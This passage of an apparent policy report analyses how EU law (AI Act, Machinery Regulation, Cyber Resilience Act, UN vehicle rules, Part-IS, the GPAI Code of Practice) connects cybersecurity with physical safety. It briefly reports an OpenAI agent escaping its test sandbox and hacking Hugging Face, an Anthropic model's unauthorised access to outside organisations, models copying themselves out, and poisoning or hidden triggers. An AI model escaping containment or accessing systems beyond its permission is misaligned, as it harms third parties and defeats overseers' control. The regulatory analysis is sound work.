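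The delegated acts may never apply to an ordinary forklift. They cover only AI that is high-risk under Article 6(1), and a person detector that is built into the truck and uses a frozen model seems to fall outside that class. If so, the truck's manufacturer must comply with sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 under either regime, and the transfer changes nothing for them. The transfer matters much more for self-evolving systems and for detectors sold separately.

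Ståhl and Romani, writing for the ETUC, object that the transfer splits up the EU's rules on AI safety and leaves workers waiting for replacements whose content nobody knows. They accept that AI Act standards can provide continuity, but point out that a standard cannot create a protection missing from the law. They also argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate work. This argument is strong, since Article 9(10), for example, lets a manufacturer combine its risk assessments.

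Their description of a two-year gap is less convincing. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk products to 2 August 2028, so they would not have applied to machinery before then anyway. A gap will open only if the delegated acts are late or weaker than those requirements. The Machinery Regulation also already has some rules on learning systems, though none on bias or the quality of training data.

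The case for a single regime is that the danger comes from the whole machine. If the AI fails to detect a person, whether the truck injures them depends on its speed, its load and its second detector, which an assessment of the AI alone does not cover. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a commentary from a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, adds that manufacturers should no longer need separate assessments for the AI component and the complete machine. EUROGIP also warns that the result will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

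Neither side says much about the assessors. Notified bodies that examine high-risk AI in products still in Section A must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and the designation specifies which types of AI they may assess, such as systems that process images and video. Machinery is not in Section A. The delegated acts must carry over manufacturers' duties, but the amendment does not require them to carry over this check on assessors. The ETUC reports that machinery bodies already have to show competent staff and sound procedures, partly on test models, when they seek accreditation for AI. A single assessment of the whole machine is better than two partial ones if the assessor understands the model, so the Commission should set an equivalent competence test for machinery assessors.

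### Vehicles: approval before sale

A national approval authority must approve each new vehicle type before the carmaker may sell it, usually with help from a testing organisation called a technical service. UN Regulations 155 and 156, adopted in 2020, made cybersecurity and software updates part of this approval. The EU has required compliance for new vehicle types since July 2022 and for all new vehicles since July 2024.

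Under Regulation 155, the authority first examines how the carmaker finds, assesses and handles cyber risks across development, production and support, and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. For each vehicle type, the carmaker must then identify the critical elements, assess the risks to them and test its protective measures. The risk assessment must cover how the elements affect one another. An attacker who enters through the entertainment system may, for instance, be able to send messages to the brakes. The authority or technical service reviews the documents and tests a sample vehicle to check whether the carmaker has implemented the documented measures.

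An annex lists threats that every carmaker must consider, including falsified settings for brakes or airbags. The carmaker must also consider the possible impact of an attack, and the annex's examples begin with effects on the vehicle's safe operation. In this step, the carmaker has to trace a weakness to physical harm. But the regulation does not define how much danger is acceptable, and it lets the carmaker analyse accidental faults separately. The annex does not name stickers on traffic signs or poisoned training data. Such attacks are still within the regulation's scope because carmakers must consider "any other relevant risk", but the authority has no list entry to remind it to ask about them.

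Regulation 156 deals with the patching dilemma more directly than the other sectors' rules. Before each update, the carmaker must assess whether it could affect the vehicle's safety or any characteristic the authority has approved. If an approved characteristic changes, the carmaker may have to return to the authority before releasing the update. The carmaker must also protect the update against manipulation. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must return to the earlier version or go into a safe state. The vehicle must also prevent driving during an update if that would be dangerous.

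Suppose a carmaker retrains its pedestrian detector to resist a printed pattern, and the new version recognises fewer kneeling people. Regulation 156 requires the carmaker to look for such side effects, even though the update is for security. It does not prescribe a test that would find them, and the carmaker's standard braking tests with upright dummies might show no change.

Rules for automated driving connect cybersecurity and safety most closely. UN Regulation 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision, requires the technical service to confirm that the safety analysis covers cyberattacks that could affect the vehicle's safety. The carmaker may reuse its work under Regulation 155 for that part. The same analysis must cover faults, misuse and situations that the system interprets incorrectly, so it addresses accidental and malicious causes together. The EU's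 Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles, takes a similar approach. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety concept and safety management, and tests the vehicle.

Porsche stopped selling the petrol version of its Macan in the EU in 2024 because redesigning the car's electronics to comply with the cybersecurity rules would have cost too much. Carmakers evidently expect authorities to enforce the rules. Wang and colleagues did not compare cars approved under Regulation 155 with older ones, so their test drives provide little evidence on whether the approved cars are harder to attack.

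Vehicles are also in Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. When the Commission adopts certain new vehicle rules, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account. This duty has applied since 27 July 2026. It has no deadline, and "take into account" is weaker than the instruction for machinery, where the new rules must reflect the requirements by a fixed date.

### Aviation: security risks that affect flight

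Aviation law has separate rules for the aircraft and for the organisations around it. EASA's certification specifications for large aeroplanes require protection against "intentional unauthorised electronic interactions" that could reduce the aeroplane's safety. EASA checks this before certifying the design. Another paragraph of the specifications covers accidental failures, so the manufacturer has to connect the two requirements.

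The rules for organisations, known as Part-IS, have applied to aircraft designers, manufacturers and airports since October 2025, and to airlines, maintenance companies, air traffic services and others since February 2026. An organisation must identify which of its systems, data and connections with suppliers are exposed, and find the security risks that could affect aviation safety. It then rates each risk by how likely the attack is and how severe the safety consequences would be.

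If an airline's pilots use a tablet to calculate take-off speeds, someone who manipulated the weight data could cause them to try to lift off too early or too late. Part-IS requires the airline to assess this effect on the take-off as well as the breach of the tablet. The assessment needs someone who knows how pilots use the tablet's figures and whether a cross-check would expose the error.

Part-IS also prohibits security measures that introduce new unacceptable risks to aviation safety. Before setting the tablet to lock after several wrong passwords, an airline would therefore have to consider what happens if the pilots need it during an emergency. This rule is more practical than NIST's ban on any security measure that impairs safety, because it allows small losses of safety that are worth accepting.

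National aviation authorities or EASA, which already supervise flight safety, check compliance with Part-IS. An organisation can get an exemption if it shows that its activities pose no security risk to aviation safety. Because Part-IS is closely tied to safety, it excludes attacks that cause only disruption. In September 2025, ransomware in check-in software from Collins Aerospace disrupted Heathrow, Brussels and Berlin airports. Thousands of passengers queued, but aircraft could still fly safely, so such an attack is mainly a matter for other cybersecurity laws. Part-IS is too new for there to be a meaningful record of how well it works.

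The AI Act already required the Commission to consider the Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems in some aviation rules. The July 2026 amendment extended this to further rules under Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, the EU's main aviation safety law, including those on training organisations, air operations, airports and air traffic controllers. According to a recital, the change is a technical correction and does not affect aviation's existing authorities and procedures. As with vehicles, the Commission only has to take the requirements into account when it adopts new rules, and it has no deadline. EASA began its own work earlier, consulting on detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025.

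### Medical devices: short requirements and long guidance

The 2017 Medical Device Regulation covers cybersecurity in a few lines of Annex I. Manufacturers must develop software according to the state of the art, taking into account "risk management, including information security". They must specify the security measures that a hospital's network needs for the software to work as intended. They must also protect devices, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop them from working as intended.

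Someone with such access to an infusion pump could change the dose, so this last requirement covers the attack on the Symbiq pump described earlier. The manufacturer's duty to trace how an intrusion could affect the patient follows from the general requirement to identify hazards, estimate their risks and reduce them as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. The regulation does not state this duty explicitly.

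Most of the detail is in MDCG 2019-16, guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, a body of national authorities chaired by the Commission. The guidance describes security risk management as a process that runs alongside safety risk management, with a link wherever a security risk can affect safety. It also covers the harm that overly strict security can do to patients, for example when a doctor cannot access a device in an emergency. Biasin and colleagues note that an annex to the guidance describes serious attacks and their consequences for patients. A manufacturer can start its own analysis from these examples.

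Biasin and colleagues also stress that the guidance is not binding, whereas the AI Act deals with cybersecurity in the law itself. This difference matters most for attacks on the model. They regard data poisoning as the biggest threat to AI that learns from data. An attack on a shared model can harm patients in many hospitals. Article 15 of the AI Act covers training data, which the few lines on cybersecurity in the Medical Device Regulation do not mention, and it will apply directly to high-risk AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028.

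A notified body must examine every medical device above the lowest risk class, which includes most software that helps doctors diagnose or treat patients. Once the AI Act's requirements apply, the same body can examine how the manufacturer protected the training data and what would happen to a patient if that protection failed. Joint guidance from June 2025, MDCG 2025-6, explains how manufacturers can combine the evidence for the AI Act and medical device law. The July 2026 amendment requires the Commission to publish, by 1 August 2027, further guidelines on combining risk management and avoiding duplicate work.

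The July amendment left medical devices in Section A, but this may change. A revision of medical device law that the Commission proposed in December 2025 would move them to Section B as well, add explicit cybersecurity requirements, and create a duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. The proposal appears to still be before Parliament and the Council in early December 2026. If they adopt it as proposed, devices would have a clearer security rule, but Article 15 would no longer apply to them directly. Legislators should then at least copy Article 15's duty to guard against poisoned data into device law, which currently has no equivalent.

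### The four sectors compared

Aviation law has the clearest duty to trace a security weakness to the harm it could cause, because every risk rating includes the severity of the safety consequences and the authority that checks the rating also supervises flight safety. The Machinery Regulation's duty is nearly as direct, but for most machines nobody outside the company checks compliance before sale. An outside body always checks cars, but manufacturers can keep their files on faults and attacks separate, except for automated driving.

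No sector seems to have published figures on how often its assessors find a security weakness that could injure someone, so this ranking is based on the wording of the rules. Accident statistics will not settle the ranking soon either, because even data on ordinary machinery accidents are poor. The European Commission's researchers struggled with inconsistent and incomplete national data, and members of the expert group asked for more work on whether the machine itself had been at fault.

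| Sector | What the law connects | Who checks before sale or during operation | What it omits or leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | Corruption of software or data, and foreseeable attacks on controls, with hazardous situations | Usually the manufacturer; a notified body for self-evolving safety systems and some other products | Clear duties on training data; records of a frozen model's decisions; an AI competence test for assessors |
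| Vehicles | Cyber threats with safe operation; updates with approved safety characteristics | Approval authority and technical service | A compulsory joint analysis outside automated driving; named attacks on AI models |
| Aviation | Security risks with the severity of their effects on flight safety; security measures with the new risks they create | EASA or the national aviation authority | Attacks that only disrupt; a deadline for AI requirements |
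| Medical devices | Unauthorised access with the device's intended function, and through risk management with harm to patients | A notified body above the lowest risk class | Binding detail on security; attacks on AI models until Article 15 applies in August 2028 |

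## General-purpose AI models: one framework for safety and security

Unlike the manufacturer of a car or a forklift, the developer of a general-purpose AI model often doesn't know what the product will be used for, and so can't work out what a security failure would do to the people nearby. Nolte and colleagues describe such models as able to perform tasks they were not originally trained for. Large language models are the best-known kind. The same model may answer homework questions, write control software and read warehouse signs, so its developer has to consider harm from products the developer has never seen.

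### Theft, tampering and shared flaws

Many of the safeguards on such a model are outside the model. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can filter requests and answers, block abusive users and watch for misuse. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without these safeguards. The copy may still refuse dangerous requests, but the thief can train it further until it stops refusing.

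Suppose people send the model 10,000 requests a year for help with a serious attack, and the developer's safeguards stop all but one in 1,000. The model then helps in 10 cases. If there is also a 2% chance each year that a thief copies the model and uses it without the safeguards for another 10,000 such requests, theft adds 200 cases on average. Safeguards ten times as good would lower the expected total from 210 to 201, while halving the chance of theft would lower it to 110. With these invented numbers, protecting the model from theft improves safety far more than strengthening its safeguards.

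An intruder can also do harm without copying anything. Someone with access to the developer's systems could plant a hidden trigger, like the one Huang and colleagues put into robot models, and the developer would then deliver it to every customer. Accidental flaws spread the same way. If a model tends to treat printed text as commands, forklifts, delivery robots and cleaning machines from ten manufacturers may all have that weakness, and each manufacturer may think only its own machines are affected.

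### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A risk is systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

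CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties for providers of these models: evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure.

The details are in a voluntary code, which the Commission published in July 2025. The Safety and Security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments. A provider can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but adherence is not conclusive evidence of it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that only harmonised standards give a presumption of conformity, and that the July 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to give a code general validity.

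### One document and one decision

Each signatory writes a Safety and Security Framework, a single document on how it will keep systemic risks acceptable. It defines risk tiers, mostly by what a model can do, and describes the safety and security measures each tier requires. It also estimates when the company's models will reach the next tier and names who is responsible. Some companies had similar documents before the code's rules applied. Future of Life Institute (2025) compares several of these with the code, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

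Before a model goes on the market, the provider must assess at least four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk, the provider develops scenarios, tests the model, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the provider must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead.

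The chapter's approach is close to a joint analysis of safety and security, because its list of possible causes includes unreliable performance as well as theft, poor infrastructure security and the removal of safeguards by an attacker. The provider must also leave a safety margin in case someone circumvents or disables its protections. Estimates may use words such as "moderate" instead of numbers.

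### Separate measures against misuse and theft

The chapter puts safety and security measures under separate commitments. Safety measures affect what the model does and who can use it. They include cleaning the training data, filtering the model's answers and giving access to a few vetted users first. These measures must withstand attackers who try to bypass them through prompts or further training, so the provider has to test them against such attacks.

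Security measures mainly protect the model's weights. The provider decides which attackers to defend against, but must include a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million for the operation. Typical measures are encryption, a register of every copy and strict limits on staff access.

The provider must also guard against insider threats, which the chapter defines unusually broadly to include spies, disgruntled employees, accidental leaks, and AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company. This avoids a problem with Article 15, which describes attackers as "unauthorised third parties".

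One exemption from the security commitment is harder to defend. It covers any model less capable than one that anyone can already download. The exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief could download the better model instead. But it also removes the commitment to check training data for tampering, and a hidden trigger in the weaker model could still reach every product that uses it. As downloadable models improve, a model may become exempt while thousands of machines depend on it. Article 55 contains no such exemption, so a careful provider would continue to protect the model.

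Both kinds of failure lead to the same incident reports. The provider must send an initial report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, perhaps because a stolen model can go on causing harm. The final report must explain the root cause, including any failure or circumvention of safeguards, so investigators have to consider both malfunction and attack.

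### Who is responsible for the risk

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study from October, examines how providers should interpret the commitment on responsibility. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it identifies as most in need of clarification. The study combines legal analysis with best practice from other safety-critical industries to produce priorities and a checklist.

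Measure 8.1 requires providers to assign four responsibilities. They can choose their own arrangement, but the code presumes that the following one is sufficient if it suits the risks:

| Responsibility | Task | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervise how the company manages systemic risk | A board committee or an independent body |
| Ownership | Manage the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and managers below them |
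| Support and monitoring | Help and check the risk owners, and carry out risk assessments | An executive who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tell the board whether the company's risk management is adequate | For example, the head of internal audit |

The people responsible must also have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

Each of these responsibilities covers both safety and security. Suppose researchers who test a model's safeguards copy its weights to a poorly protected server because the tests run faster there. The head of research is responsible for both the tests and the risk of theft. The executive who monitors risk has no product to launch and can object, and the board committee should hear about both problems.

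Measure 8.1 does not specify who decides if the head of research and the head of security disagree. It does not mention a head of security, although one of its examples is a vice president for the company's Safety and Security Framework. A provider that wants a joint arrangement should therefore name who settles such conflicts.

### How well the chapter connects the two

The chapter integrates safety and security best in the decision to release a model, because the provider has to consider both before accepting the risk. It mostly treats them separately in the choice of measures.

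The chapter recognises that safety and security can conflict, for example over evaluators' access to a model. People who test for dangerous capabilities may need the version with the fewest safeguards, which is also the version a thief would most want. The provider must give evaluators adequate access, take the added security risk into account and protect the tests. The chapter leaves the provider to balance access against security, which is probably right, since the balance depends on the model and the test.

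The connection is weaker for AI agents that attack other companies. Euronews reported that in summer 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The chapter lists sandboxes, closed environments for running a model, as a way to stop the model from copying itself out. But an agent can attack another company over the network without taking its weights with it. A security team that followed the list literally could build a sandbox that keeps the weights in but still lets the agent reach the internet. The assessment of loss of control should reveal this problem, but only if the people who write the scenarios talk to those who build the sandbox.

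### Signatories and enforcement

The signatories that the Commission listed in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Providers that have not signed must still comply with Article 55 and show their compliance in another way.

The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's AI Office, which supervises them, could not enforce them until a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before its enforcement powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways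 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents: the attack on Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. It found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response.

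On 6 December the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. One difficulty may be that its duties concern models that providers put on the market, while the OpenAI agent escaped during testing. The code covers development before release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

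The Commission's questions cover safety and security together, but there is no decision yet on whether a provider's framework connects them adequately. Checking this will be difficult with so few staff. In an open letter that Uuk describes, civil society groups and researchers point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify those claims.

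### What a forklift manufacturer learns

Suppose the forklift's manufacturer adds a general-purpose model so it can follow spoken orders and read aisle signs, while the separate camera model still triggers the brake. The manufacturer needs to know how often the new model misreads a sign, whether a printed message can redirect it, and whether anyone has tampered with it.

Article 53 of the AI Act requires most providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build the models into their own systems. The documentation has to explain the model's capabilities and limitations, including its intended tasks, its input and output formats and the kind of data used in training. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code's Transparency chapter, signatories commit to providing this documentation and to answering requests for further information that the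 manufacturer needs, normally within 14 days. But the Act's minimum list does not include security test results or error rates for reading warehouse signs.

The provider's Model Report to the AI Office is more informative. It contains test results, known limitations of the safeguards and the conditions under which the provider would no longer consider the risks acceptable. The manufacturer has no right to see it. At most, the provider must publish a summary, which can leave out details that would help attackers or reveal commercial secrets.

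Even the full report might not answer the manufacturer's questions, because it deals with systemic risks. If the model misreads a faded "pedestrians only" sign, a truck could injure a worker. But much weaker models make the same mistake, so the risk is not specific to the most advanced capabilities. The provider probably does not have to assess this risk, even if thousands of trucks use the model.

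| What the manufacturer wants to know | Where the answer may be | Does it have a right to the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks and inputs suit the model? | Documentation for product makers | Yes, in most cases |
| How well do the safeguards resist attacks? | Model Report | Only to a published summary, where one is required |
| Can a printed message redirect the truck? | The provider's tests, if there are any | Possibly, if it needs this to understand the model's limitations |
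| Has anyone stolen or tampered with the model? | Incident report to the AI Office | No explicit right in the Safety and Security chapter |

Lift manufacturers are in a better position. If the model is part of a high-risk system in a lift, Article 25(4) requires the lift's manufacturer and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the manufacturer needs to comply with the Act. The July amendment, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from this duty, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. But Article 25 does not apply to machinery, so the forklift's manufacturer has to negotiate these terms itself.

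The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that model developers give product makers the information they need to manage risk, and that product makers ask for more where necessary. A forklift manufacturer should at least ask for information about known failures involving printed instructions, advance notice of new versions and a prompt warning if someone tampers with the model. A small company may not have enough bargaining power to get all this. It can still test the model with its own signs, and it should not let the model control the brake, the speed limit or access to pedestrian lanes.

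## Updates, incident reports and liability after sale

A forklift that passed every check before sale can become dangerous later because of a bad update, a missing update or a cyberattack. EU law must then determine whether the changed forklift needs a new assessment, who reports an accident and who pays for the injury.

### When a security fix needs a new assessment

The AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation all treat a product as new after a "substantial modification", so it normally needs a new conformity assessment. Each defines the term differently.

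| Law | A change after sale is substantial if |
|---|---|
| AI Act | the original conformity assessment did not plan for it, and it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes the intended purpose |
| Cyber Resilience Act | it affects compliance with the essential requirements for products, or changes the intended purpose |
| Machinery Regulation | the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and the machine therefore needs protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength |

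In the camera example, the manufacturer retrained the model so that a printed pattern no longer hides people. The new version misses fewer people overall, but it overlooks some kneeling workers whom the old version detected.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, this is probably not a substantial modification. A recital excludes security updates that reduce cybersecurity risk without changing the intended purpose, even if they alter how a function performs. According to a vendor's summary, Star's *EU Cyber Resilience Act new implementation guidance*, the Commission's July 2026 guidance treats fixes that involve significant technical changes the same way.

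Calling something a security update does not settle the matter, however. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, suggests checking whether an update opens a new route for attackers, makes a new kind of attack possible, or makes a known attack more or less likely or harmful. The retrained model has no new external connection, but the manufacturer would have to test whether a different pattern can now fool it more easily. These checks would miss the problem with kneeling workers because it doesn't involve an attack, so a fix can pass them and still make some workers less safe.

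The result changes if the manufacturer ships the new model together with a feature that lets supervisors steer trucks by phone, because that feature gives attackers a new target. Combining the feature with a security update does not affect whether it is a substantial modification, according to a recital in Springlex's copy of the act (2024).

The Machinery Regulation does take accidents into account, but its threshold for a substantial change is high. The manufacturer could argue that the risk has fallen because the total number of misses has, although the risk has risen in a warehouse where people often kneel at low shelves. Even if the risk has risen, the change is substantial only if the truck needs something like a laser scanner wired into its braking controls. If a lower speed setting is enough, the change probably isn't substantial. It is also unclear whether a manufacturer's own update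 can count as one that it "did not plan". The sensible reading is that the plan must date from the original assessment, since otherwise no manufacturer's update could be a substantial change.

A manufacturer that does not need a new assessment must still correct, withdraw or recall trucks with the new model if it has reason to believe that they do not comply with the regulation.

The AI Act's test for substantial modification does not apply directly to machinery. The Commission must carry certain provisions over into machinery law, but the list in the text published by the Future of Life Institute does not include the rules on substantial modification. The narrower machinery test will therefore remain unless legislators change it.

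The AI Act's test will apply to a lift with a high-risk door camera, and retraining could easily meet it. A recital gives a new operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and new errors in detecting people seem at least as important. The provider can prepare by describing future retraining in the original assessment, with limits on what may change. It might commit to releasing a new version only if the camera does not miss people more often in any common posture, including kneeling.

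The AI Act's transitional rules may discourage security fixes. If a manufacturer sells the first unit of a lift model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling new units without meeting the requirements for high-risk AI unless the design changes significantly. Retraining the door camera to resist an attack might count as a significant change and bring the lift under all of these requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act also exempts older products until someone substantially modifies them, but it largely avoids this problem by making an exception for security updates.

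Responsibility can also pass to another company. If the warehouse hires a software firm to retrain the model on the warehouse's photographs, and the change is substantial, the firm generally takes on the manufacturer's duties for the parts the change affects. A firm that knows machine learning but has no experience with machine safety might not expect this.

### One accident and its reports

Suppose an attacker sends a forged update to a large food wholesaler's forklifts, and a flaw in the signature check lets them install it. On Thursday morning, one forklift fails to detect a worker and crushes her leg. The wholesaler tells the manufacturer the same day. The following Monday at 10:00, the manufacturer's engineers find the forged file.

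Article 14 of the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. This event is both, because an attacker has exploited the flaw and introduced malicious code. The duty has applied since 11 September 2026 and includes products sold before the act's main requirements take effect in December 2027. The manufacturer has to send:

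- an early warning by Tuesday at 10:00, 24 hours after becoming aware;
- a fuller notification by Thursday at 10:00, 72 hours after becoming aware;
- a final report on the vulnerability within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available, and one on the incident within a month of the 72-hour notification.

The manufacturer submits the reports through a single platform to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT), usually in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. It must also inform affected users, so the wholesaler should learn why its truck failed.

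The NIS 2 Directive covers organisations rather than products, mainly medium-sized and large companies in listed sectors, which include food wholesale and machinery manufacturing. Both companies may therefore have to report incidents. The directive probably wouldn't cover a furniture warehouse with the same trucks.

An incident is significant under NIS 2 if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the company, or considerable damage to others. A forged update that can injure workers probably qualifies. The company must warn its national CSIRT or another competent authority within 24 hours, send a notification within 72 hours and normally send a final report within a month of that notification. The wholesaler's deadlines probably start only when the manufacturer tells it about the forged file, because until then it doesn't know that the accident involved a cybersecurity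 incident.

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a "serious incident" to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. Serious incidents include a death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official online text, sets a general limit of 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit for a death is 10 days, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* notes.

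Article 73 does not bind the forklift's manufacturer, because machinery is now in Section B of Annex I. The future AI requirements for machinery must reflect Article 73, but only for systems that count as high-risk. Lift manufacturers will have to comply with the article from 2 August 2028, when the high-risk classification of AI in products begins to apply. Medical device manufacturers already report serious incidents to health authorities under their own law, with the same deadlines of 15 days in general and 10 days for a death.

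Machinery law has no comparable deadline for reporting accidents. From 20 January 2027, a manufacturer that has reason to believe a non-compliant machine endangers people must immediately inform the national authorities. For consumer products, the General Product Safety Regulation goes further and requires manufacturers to report, without undue delay, accidents that cause death or serious injury. An industrial forklift is not a consumer product, so the authority most likely to learn of the worker's leg injury is the labour inspectorate or accident insurer, which receives the employer's report under national law.

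| Rules | Who reports | To whom | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturer | CSIRT and ENISA | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |
| NIS 2 | Wholesaler, and manufacturer if covered | CSIRT or competent authority | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system, but not yet for machinery | Market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for critical infrastructure |
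| Machinery Regulation | Manufacturer, if a non-compliant truck endangers people | National authorities for machinery | Immediately |
| Workplace accident law | Employer | Labour inspectorate or accident insurer | Depends on the country |

### Injuries and vulnerabilities that go unreported

In this example, the manufacturer found the forged file. If its engineers had blamed the accident on an ordinary model error, as they easily could have, nobody would have sent a report under the Cyber Resilience Act, because the 24-hour deadline starts only when the manufacturer becomes aware of the attack. The labour inspectorate would have known about the injury, but no cybersecurity authority would have.

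Conversely, if the engineers find the forged file before anyone is hurt, the CSIRT and ENISA learn of the attack. The CSIRT must pass relevant information to the authority that enforces the Cyber Resilience Act, but a different authority may enforce machinery law in that country. Unless the two authorities share information or the manufacturer reports separately under machinery law, the officials with expertise in braking may never learn that someone was able to disable the brakes. Even if the product were a lift, Article 73 would not require a report, because a near miss is not a serious incident.

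If a researcher finds the flaw before any attacker uses it, the manufacturer does not have to report it under Article 14. This limits the number of reports and keeps unpatched flaws out of a central database. But it also means a safety authority investigating several unexplained accidents might not know the trucks had a flaw that could explain them.

Another gap could come from an attempt to avoid duplicate reports. The European Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), would limit what some companies must report under Article 73. For high-risk uses listed in Annex III, companies with equivalent duties under laws such as NIS 2 would report only violations of fundamental rights, according to Latham & Watkins. Suppose an electricity company's AI injures a technician through an ordinary error. NIS 2 mainly covers compromised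 data and services, so the company might not have to report the injury under either NIS 2 or Article 73. The final guidance should make clear that the exception applies only when the other law covers the same harm. No final version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

Repairs can also destroy evidence. Article 73 prohibits a provider from altering the system during an investigation in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes, unless it has first informed the authorities. But the Cyber Resilience Act requires the manufacturer to fix vulnerabilities without delay. A lift manufacturer can usually comply with both by copying the installed software and logs before making repairs, but its security team has to know that accident investigators will need the copies.

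### The proposed single entry point

In November 2025 the Commission proposed that companies report incidents once, through an EU portal operated by ENISA, which would forward each report to the right authorities. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that is separate from the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting* lists six affected laws, including NIS 2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the General Data Protection Regulation, but not the AI Act. For NIS 2, the portal would change where companies send reports but not the deadlines, the required content or the events that trigger a report, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*.

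In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the industry association DIGITALEUROPE called for the portal to include the AI Act as well, and for one harmonised template. It also wanted reporting deadlines aligned, because different deadlines force companies to file premature updates.

Six member states opposed the portal for almost the opposite reason. In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden set out their objections in the *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that:

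- national CSIRTs help victims as well as collecting reports, and rely on trust built over years;
- most companies operate in one or a few countries and would gain little from an EU portal;
- a database of incidents from 27 countries would be a valuable target, and its failure could interrupt reporting everywhere.

They preferred to align deadlines, templates and definitions first, and proposed an ENISA website that would direct companies to the right national authority without collecting any reports.

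The objection that centralised reporting creates a target for attackers is serious, although the Cyber Resilience Act already requires reports of exploited vulnerabilities to go through a shared platform. The objection about trust is probably stronger, because a company under attack needs someone who can help immediately.

On 21 October 2026, the Council agreed a negotiating position that largely gives the member states what they wanted, and announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position replaces the EU portal with a national entry point in each country and an EU information point, and adds rules for more harmonised and cross-border reporting, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament has adopted its own position, and they do not appear to have started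 by early December.

Neither version would help much in the injured worker's case. Both simplify reports about data and cybersecurity, but the accident report still goes to the labour inspectorate or insurer. A single portal could have sent the same report to a safety authority, but only if legislators had included safety laws and the form had a field for injuries.

### Who pays for the injury

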